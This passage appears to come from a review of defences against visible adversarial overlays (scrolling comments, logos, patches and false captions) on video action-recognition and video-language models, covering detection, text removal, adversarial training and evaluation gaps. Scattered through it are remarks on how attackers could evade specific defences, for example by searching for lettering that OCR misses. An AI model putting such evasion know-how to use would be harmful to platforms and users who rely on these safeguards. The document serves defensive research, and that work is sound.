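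The watermark results are hard to believe, because on both models and both datasets the attack seems to work much better with a defence than without one. The defences may damage the videos so badly that the models make mistakes even without an attack. If watermarks still almost never forced a chosen label, an average of 41% across targeted and untargeted attacks would mean an untargeted rate of about 80%, up from 46% without a defence.

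Another possibility is that the defended rates count only videos on which the attack had already succeeded. A result in the supplement suggests this. Under defence, logos without the noise had an average success rate of more than 58% overall and more than 66% in untargeted attacks, which implies a rate of about 50% in targeted attacks. With no defence, logos without noise forced the chosen label on at most 18% of the videos. A defence is unlikely to raise the targeted rate that much.

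The comments kept about five sixths of their success if both columns count all videos, but about two fifths if the defended column counts only earlier successes. The team's remark that weak targeted attacks pull down the competitors' averages fits the first reading, so the question remains open.

The results suggest that noise makes a logo easier to defend against. Removing the noise raised the defended rate, even though the noise had produced most of the targeted successes. Smoothing dampens this kind of fine detail, and a logo without noise has less of it.

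These tests do not contradict PatchCleanser's guarantee. The masks may have been too small for the logos, or C3D may have failed to recognise many of the masked videos. The team do not report the mask sizes they used, the share of videos for which the guarantee held, or whether the attacks were adaptive.

### Shuffling the frames

Hwang and colleagues built a defence on their finding that action models often recognise the action in a video even when its frames are out of order. For each position in the clip, the defence copies a short run of frames from a random place nearby. It repeats this ten times and combines the model's outputs.

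Shuffling raised I3D's accuracy under norm-bounded noise from 0.3% to 94.1% and lowered its accuracy on clean videos only from 100% to 97.7%. Accuracy under attack rose only to 37.6% on X3D, another convolutional network. The team also tested flickering and noise in a single frame, but did not test comments, logos or patches.

Shuffling frames works when the attack depends on their order, which a still logo doesn't because it looks the same in every frame. Shuffling would make scrolling comments jump by a few pixels, which might weaken the attack or might add the kind of jerky movement that confuses convolutional networks.

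Hwang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that accounted for the random shuffling. I3D's accuracy against it was 97.6%, higher than against the ordinary attack. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so this adaptive attack cannot have been the strongest available.

A newer result supports this doubt. In VCR-Bench, the 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, shuffling raised average accuracy across all models from 5.2% to only 5.3% against the same type of attack. The benchmark used different models and twice the noise limit of the earlier test. Plinskiy and colleagues say they use adaptive attacks wherever the defence allows it, but the results table does not mark which rows are adaptive.

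### Training on several kinds of attack

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the video. The defender repeatedly generates attacks against the current model and trains it to label the attacked videos correctly. Lo and Patel had already applied this method to video when Chen and colleagues dismissed it as difficult to do.

MultiBN is designed to make one model resist both norm-bounded noise and visible patches. These attacks shift a network's internal values in different ways, which causes problems for batch normalisation, a standard component that relies on typical averages and spreads of those values. MultiBN therefore keeps three versions of this component, one each for clean videos, norm-bounded noise and visible patches. A small extra network sets the weight given to each version, and the rest of the model is shared.

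For the visible patches, the attacker filled a 30-by-30-pixel square with optimised noise in every frame, covering about 7% of the picture. Other tests used borders 10 pixels wide, which the model had not been trained on. The attacker had white-box access to the whole system, including the network that selects between versions.

| Training, UCF-101 | Clean videos | Noise squares | Noise borders | Norm-bounded noise |
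|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Noise squares only | 82.6% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 12.5% |
| MultiBN | 74.2% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 44.6% |

This is the most encouraging result for visible patches on video, because the attacks were adaptive and the borders were new to the model. Lo and Patel also tried attacks designed to mislead the network that chooses between versions, but these were no more effective than ordinary attacks. The gains were much smaller on HMDB-51, where accuracy on attacked videos rose from 0% to 23.7% for squares and to 7.8% for borders, while accuracy on clean videos fell from 65.1% to 51.1%.

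Training on squares alone gave better results on squares, borders and clean videos, so a defender worried only about overlays might prefer it. But Lo and Patel tested no text or logos. Adversarial training works best when later attacks resemble those in training, and white captions look little like squares of coloured noise. The selecting network might treat a video with captions as clean and rely on the version with the least protection against patches. The obvious next experiment would be to add comments to the training videos.

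### Checking the label with a second model

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, try to detect an attack instead of undoing it. Their detector gives 32 frames to CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, and measures how well each frame fits every action label. It averages the results and turns them into shares that add up to 1. A large disagreement between these shares and the action model's output counts as a sign of an attack:

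α = ½ [D(p_a ‖ p_c) + D(p_c ‖ p_a)], with D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p_a comes from the action model and p_c from CLIP. The detector flags a video if α exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using clean videos.

Treating the action model's top label as certain gave an average AUC of 0.911 over 16 combinations of attack and model. AUC is the chance that a random attacked video gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using the model's actual probabilities for each label lowered the average to 0.736, because some attacks produce a wrong label with low confidence. Shuffling the frames and checking whether the output changes gave an AUC of 0.645.

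The detector was tested against four attacks (two kinds of norm-bounded noise, single-frame noise and flickering), none of which was an overlay. The attacker had white-box access to the action model but did not try to fool CLIP, so the attacks were not adapted to the detector.

The detector relies on CLIP not making the same mistake as the action model. This is reasonable for invisible noise but risky for text, because CLIP can recognise written words. If an attacker gets the action model to output "billiards" and also writes "billiards" on the screen, CLIP may give the same wrong label. The original bullet-screen captions describe the scene, so they might instead push CLIP towards the true action and make the attack easier to detect.

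The detector can also raise a false alarm when the action model makes an ordinary mistake, because the two models will disagree and the detector cannot distinguish the mistake from an attack. Mumcu and Yilmaz did not test this case, since they used only clean videos that the action model had labelled correctly.

### What the current benchmark covers

VCR-Bench is the closest thing to a common test for all these methods. It includes 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defences. Most of the attacks are forms of norm-bounded noise, and others bend the picture slightly or restyle the whole video, but none is a text overlay, logo or adversarial patch. (One entry, Square Attack, changes the picture in square blocks, but within a norm limit.)

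The defences include JPEG compression, cropping and resizing, random noise, frame shuffling, blurring, rotation and two methods that use image-generating models to clean the video. The published table covers six of the simpler ones. Rotation did best against the basic norm-bounded attack, but it raised accuracy only from 5.2% to 14.0%.

Some of these filters could affect some overlays more than others. A temporal median, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value from several neighbouring frames. A thin vertical stroke that moves one pixel per frame covers any given pixel only briefly, so the filter might remove it. Horizontal strokes would largely remain because they move along their own length, and a still logo would not change at all. In the benchmark, this filter slightly lowered accuracy against every attack in the table.

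VCR-Bench's list of defences does not include smoothing by edge strength, watermark removal or PatchCleanser. Even if someone added the comment attack to the benchmark, it could not yet test that attack against the defences designed for patches.

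## Why attacks that look like ordinary content are hard to screen out

Smoothing and masking look for something unusual in the picture, such as very sharp detail or one dominant region. Comments, captions and logos need not look unusual, which suggests a general argument that attacks of this kind are hard to stop:

1. To screen out attacks, a filter needs a feature that attacks have and normal videos lack.
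2. Normal videos are full of comments, captions and logos, so the presence of an overlay is not such a feature.
3. A filter strict enough to stop the attacks will therefore also block or damage many normal videos.

The argument that these attacks are hard to screen out is persuasive if the filter has to decide which videos to block, but much weaker if the defender treats every overlay the same way, whether or not it is an attack.

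### Features that give an attack away

A filter can use information from outside the video, such as the hundreds or thousands of near-identical uploads that the comment attack uses to query the model. This would not catch a false caption aimed at a video-language model, because that attack needs no queries.

Attacks generated by the same program may share features that ordinary overlays lack. In the published comment attack, up to four lines of white text repeat the same sentence in the same font and move exactly one pixel per frame. A classifier could learn to recognise this pattern, but the attacker could easily change the font, colour or speed.

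In *Dyslexify*, a study of CLIP, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to separate ordinary photographs from copies with a false word added. It separated them perfectly, but only by learning superficial traits of the added text, so the researchers concluded that it would not generalise.

They also tried a signal from one component of CLIP that responds to any text. It separated the two sets less well, with an AUC of 0.887. Many of the ordinary photographs with a high signal contained watermarks or copyright tags. As the argument predicts, an attacker can easily avoid a narrow feature, but a broader one also picks out normal content.

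### Removing all the text

A platform doesn't have to know which text is an attack. It could remove all the text from a private copy of each upload and give that copy to the model, while viewers still see the original. This would harm innocent uploaders only if the model did worse on the copy without text. Chen and colleagues suggested removing text as a defence but did not test it.

Hufe and colleagues tested a crude form of screening on photographs. They located text with optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads text in pictures, and heavily blurred each text box. The table shows how often CLIP models of five sizes correctly identified the main object after the blurring.

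| CLIP model | Ordinary photos | Ordinary photos, text blurred | Photos with a false word | False word blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 74.4% | 74.3% | 46.9% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 83.9% | 54.1% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 83.2% | 46.7% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG (largest) | 85.1% | 84.9% | 61.9% | 80.8% |

Blurring recovered 79 to 90% of the accuracy lost to the false words and barely affected accuracy on ordinary photographs. Action recognition also seldom depends on written text, so removing text should reduce accuracy only slightly.

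The false words misled CLIP by their meaning, which a heavy blur destroys. Blurring may not stop the comment attack, though, because the comments probably work through their edges and brightness, and a blurred white comment still leaves a pale band across the picture.

Newer tools reconstruct the scene behind the text instead of blurring the text. For *DeOverlay*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) added text to 1,631 clips so that they could compare each repaired video with the original. Their tool corrects the covered video in a few steps, using nearby frames that show the hidden area. If no frame shows that area, the tool must generate a plausible background.

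They measure the error with PSNR:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / e),

where e is the typical error in a colour value. The table converts their results back into e, in levels out of 255, for the pixels that the text had covered. It compares DeOverlay with *CLEAR* (2026), a subtitle remover that finds the text by itself.

| Added text | Error with DeOverlay | Error with CLEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard subtitles | 7.7 | 32 |
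| Moving text | 7.4 | 39 |
| Text in several places | 8.2 | 41 |
| Artistic titles | 12.4 | 94 |
| Faint permanent watermarks | 4.0 | 23 |

DeOverlay does well even on moving text, the category closest to scrolling comments, but Miao and colleagues gave it boxes marking the text's true position. CLEAR had no such help, and its errors were four to eight times as large. Its error of 94 levels on titles suggests that it left many of them in place, though its designers built it for subtitles, not titles or watermarks. For comparison, a half-opaque white letter brightens a pixel of value 100 by 77 levels.

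Finding the text therefore seems harder than painting over it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hint, Not Hole*, reached the same conclusion when they ran removal tools on full-length releases. Many tools copy everything outside the marked area straight from the input, so any part of the overlay that the detector misses survives:

share of the overlay left ≥ Σ_missed |x − x_clean| / Σ_overlay |x − x_clean|,

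where x is the video with the overlay and x_clean the video without it. If the detector misses one of four equally strong comments, at least 25% of the disturbance remains, however good the repair is elsewhere. Marking a larger area catches more of the text but makes the tool invent background that it could have kept.

Zhang and colleagues' own tool, HintErase, receives the whole frame and uses the marked area as a rough guide to what to remove. In one example clip, it removed song lyrics even where the mark missed their outlines or parts of some letters. For full-length videos, though, it replaces only pixels within 24 pixels of a mark, so a comment that the detector misses entirely would usually stay. The researchers show examples but give no scores.

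An attacker who queries the defended system would end up searching for text that the detector misses. *SEDiT* (2026), another subtitle remover, reports that ordinary OCR often misses stylised and blurred subtitles. The emoji version of the comment attack may contain no text for OCR to read. Neither Miao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran an action recognition model on their cleaned videos, so it is unclear how effective the comment attack would remain.

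Processing time is a smaller obstacle. A four-step version of DeOverlay processes about two frames per second on an A100, a data-centre chip, so a one-minute video would take about 12 minutes. Cleaning only the 16 frames that a model uses would take about eight seconds, but with frames far apart, the tool would have less evidence of what is behind the text.

### Logos and insets

Text removal does not remove a logo without letters or an inserted rectangle of billiards footage. DeOverlay finds its targets with OCR, so someone has to supply a separate mask for a logo or sticker. Miao and colleagues show a few successful removals of such graphics, but they report scores only for text, and pieces of geometric watermarks remain in some of their other examples. HintErase uses a separate detector for logos and title cards because its text detector misses them.

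A logo detector might not recognise LogoStyleFool's strangely coloured logos, and the attacker can also vary the noise in them to search for versions the detector misses. Insets are even harder to screen out because news broadcasts, reaction videos and game streams all contain them, and the inset may be the most important part of the picture.

Removing overlays can also help an attacker. Someone could put a violent clip in an inset, or a threat in a caption, and the defence would delete it before the moderation model received the video. A platform could avoid this by running the model on both the original and the cleaned copy and acting if either looks harmful, though this would cause more false alarms.

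Some attacks in this group do not look ordinary, however. Jiang and colleagues' flashing rectangles of unrelated footage give a detector more cues than a caption does.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

If a defender can't remove an overlay safely, they may have to detect the attack, and the rarity of attacks then becomes a problem. Suppose that a platform receives a million videos with overlays, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other videos. (All of these figures are invented.)

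- True alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are attacks. Catching every attack would add only five true alerts. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alerts to be attacks.

The harm depends on how the platform responds to an alert. If it deletes every flagged video, it punishes about 10,000 innocent uploaders to stop 95 attackers. If a person instead reviews each alert for one minute, the work takes 168 hours, or about four working weeks, which a large platform could manage.

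The platform could reduce the work with a second automatic test, such as covering the suspicious overlay and checking whether the label changes. If this test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 attacks and 100 normal videos would remain. In practice, the two tests would probably make some of the same mistakes.

The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million videos were attacks, the first detector would raise 9,500 true alerts and 9,900 false ones. No reliable count of such attacks on real platforms seems to exist.

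Text is common in video. Miao and colleagues needed clips without text as references for their benchmark, and they rejected 569 of 2,200 candidates (26%) because OCR found text in them. These clips were not a random sample of uploads, and the text could include street signs as well as overlays.

### Would people be suspicious?

A person reviewing a flagged video can label it correctly without finding the overlay suspicious, because the attacks are meant to leave the scene understandable. A street fight is still recognizable whatever is scrolling across it. Suspicion matters more if the platform relies on viewers to report odd overlays, or if the reviewer has to work out whether the model's mistake was deliberate.

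Chen and colleagues rely only on saliency software to claim that comments arouse little suspicion. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) also uses saliency maps, but adds a test in which people marked the images where they noticed an artificial patch.

*Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020), an earlier study of this kind, reports results from 102 completed questionnaires. Participants reported a patch in 94% of the photographs with a plain adversarial patch, 37% of those with a patch made to blend in, and 12% of the untouched ones. If the 12% reflects guessing, participants actually noticed about 28% of the disguised patches.

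At a 12% false-alarm rate, reviewers would wrongly flag about 120,000 of every million normal videos, which adds to the base-rate problem. Ordinary viewers would probably report far fewer, because nobody has asked them to look for patches.

Other studies of photographs agree that disguise helps:

- In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged images with a plain patch "natural and realistic" 19% of the time, and camouflaged attacks 81% of the time.
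- In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), 114 people compared patches that a generative model had made to look natural. Some ranked them as more natural than real images.
- In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the altered image in 94.5% of pairs for an ordinary patch attack but only 4.2% for a nearly invisible one.

The IAP result concerns changes that people can hardly see, so it has little bearing on logos or comments. None of these four studies used video, where movement may draw the eye to an overlay or make it look like a normal part of the platform. Tang and colleagues came closer with a survey in which they used video and asked about anomalies, but they studied logos rather than scrolling comments.

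### Teaching a model to discount false captions

Removing all text from the video is a poor defense for a video-language model, which often has to read that text. The defender would prefer a model that ignores false captions but still uses true ones.

Qi and colleagues designed VTHM-MoE for this purpose. It processes each video with two encoders based on Qwen3-VL-8B, one specialised in reading text and the other meant to represent the scene. Both receive the same frames, including the caption, so nothing prevents the scene encoder from reading the caption too.

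The system selects the parts of the video most relevant to the question. For each part, it gives the language model the scene representation, the text representation and the difference between them. The difference is a direct sign that the text and scene may not match.

Halfway through the language model, the system measures the similarity c between the scene and text representations, from −1 to 1. It then sends each token to one of four small networks, called experts, which specialise in time, actions, objects and space. The choice depends on

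g = Gate(h) + ((1 − c) / 2) · softmax(Cls(h)),

where h is the token's current representation, Gate scores the four experts, and Cls estimates what kind of contradiction is present. If text and scene agree closely, with c = 0.9, the estimate gets a weight of only 0.05. If they conflict, with c = −0.2, the weight is 0.6. A false caption about an action should then send more tokens to the action expert, which has learnt to resist such captions.

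Qi and colleagues froze both encoders and the language model, then trained only the added parts on just over 7,000 samples from LLaVA-Video. The table compares the original Qwen3-VL-8B with VTHM-MoE on their benchmark of captioned videos. The last two columns are again estimates.

| Source of videos | Correct, false caption | Gave the caption's answer | Correct, no caption | Correct, true caption |
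|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 27.8% → 77.1% | 71.1% → 8.7% | 87% → 73–77% | 99% → 79% |
| VideoMME | 28.4% → 42.6% | 61.7% → 39.8% | 48% → 47% | 94% → 57% |
| TemporalBench | 12.1% → 52.7% | 87.9% → 47.3% | 62% → 53% | 94% → 57% |

VTHM-MoE improved accuracy under false captions most on LLaVA-Video, which also supplied the training samples, but accuracy rose by about 41 points on TemporalBench too. Ordinary fine-tuning combined with step-by-step reasoning reached only 55.9% on LLaVA-Video and 23.7% on TemporalBench. Even without the VTHM-MoE defence, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on VideoMME (60.1%) and TemporalBench (61.9%).

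Qi and colleagues say their system preserves performance on videos without captions, citing a chart of 389 matched sets of videos. But the estimates in the table suggest losses of roughly 9 to 14 points on such videos from two of the three sources. These estimates are uncertain because the paper's figures do not always agree. Elsewhere, it gives the original model 42.7% on VideoMME without captions, not 48%.

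More strikingly, VTHM-MoE gains only a little from true captions, while the original model gained a lot. It seems to have learnt mainly to rely less on all captions, rather than to tell false ones from true ones. This may be sensible if attacks are common, but on a platform where nearly all captions are true, it would probably cause more errors than it prevents.

The routing may also be weaker against slightly wrong captions, because it responds more strongly when a blatant contradiction lowers c. As the conflict grew from weak to strong, the share of errors that matched the caption fell by 19% on LLaVA-Video and about 10% on TemporalBench, but rose by 26% on VideoMME. The team did not tune the test captions against VTHM-MoE, so these were not adaptive attacks.

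### Replacing what the text means

*QuISE* edits the text in the picture without changing the model. The paper first tested whether a defence should change the text's appearance or its meaning, using 600 attacked photographs and two vision-language models. With the text unedited, the models answered 57.1% of the questions correctly. Slightly blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised the average to 64.6%. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean photographs.

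The comparison does not fully separate meaning from appearance, because two of the five changes in meaning deleted the text or covered it up. The other three kept some lettering but replaced the word with a vaguer one, such as "object" for "pen", replaced it with meaningless characters, or swapped some of its letters for symbols. The result also explains why the heavy blur in the CLIP test worked much better than the mild blur here, which left the words readable.

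The full defence works as follows.

1. The model picks out any text that might affect its answer, and OCR locates it.
2. The defence makes two edited copies of the picture, replacing the text with a different irrelevant word in each.
3. The model answers the question for both copies. If the answers agree, the defence uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original picture.

The agreement rule lets the model keep using text it needs. If the question is what a shop sign says, the two edited copies carry different words, so the model's answers differ and it keeps its original answer. But if someone has written "cat" on a picture of a dog, the model should answer "dog" for both copies.

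Across four models and 8,558 attacked pictures, this corrected 68 to 75% of the errors the attacks caused. It introduced errors in only 0.5 to 1.1% of the answers that were right despite the attack. On 9,006 clean recognition questions about aircraft, food and everyday objects, it never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

The QuISE defence lowers performance on tasks that require reading. Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal score on these tasks, compared with 40% when the defence used a single replacement and no agreement rule. Deleting the text instead protected the three open models slightly better, by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but kept 37 to 42 points less of the reading score.

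All of these tests used still images, and none used an adaptive attack. Under the agreement rule, the defence returns the original answer whenever a step fails or the two edited copies disagree. An attacker could exploit this by looking for lettering that OCR cannot locate, or a picture that makes the copies give different answers. On video, the edits would also have to stay consistent from frame to frame. Against the bullet-screen attack, replacing one set of white letters with another would leave most of the disturbance in place.

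### Switching off the parts that read

Hufe and colleagues' main defence, Dyslexify, changes CLIP itself. CLIP's image network contains attention heads, components that give different weights to different parts of the picture. The team added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention went to that area. The share was noticeably higher for a few heads in the second half of the network.

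The procedure goes through the heads one at a time, starting with the most text-sensitive, and blocks what each adds to the network's summary of the picture. It keeps a block if accuracy on pictures with false words improves, and stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by a full percentage point. It switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and between 4.5 and 10.1% of heads in the others.

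The method raised accuracy on photographs with a false word by 17 to 22 points, and it needs no extra computation once the heads are switched off. However, blurring the text was 2 to 11 points more accurate than this method on all five models.

The defence also damages the model's ability to read text. On a test of word recognition, the smallest model's score fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues recommend these models only where the danger from false text outweighs the value of being able to read.

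Dyslexify may not transfer well to video-language models. It protects only CLIP's summary of the whole picture, and many of these models also use CLIP's representations of individual parts of the picture, which can still carry the text. The tests used only still images.

They also say an adaptive test is not feasible, because typographic attacks don't let the attacker calculate which small change would help most. But the query-based attacks on action recognition models work without that calculation. An attacker could search over words, fonts and positions in the same way, keeping whichever combination still misleads the defended model.
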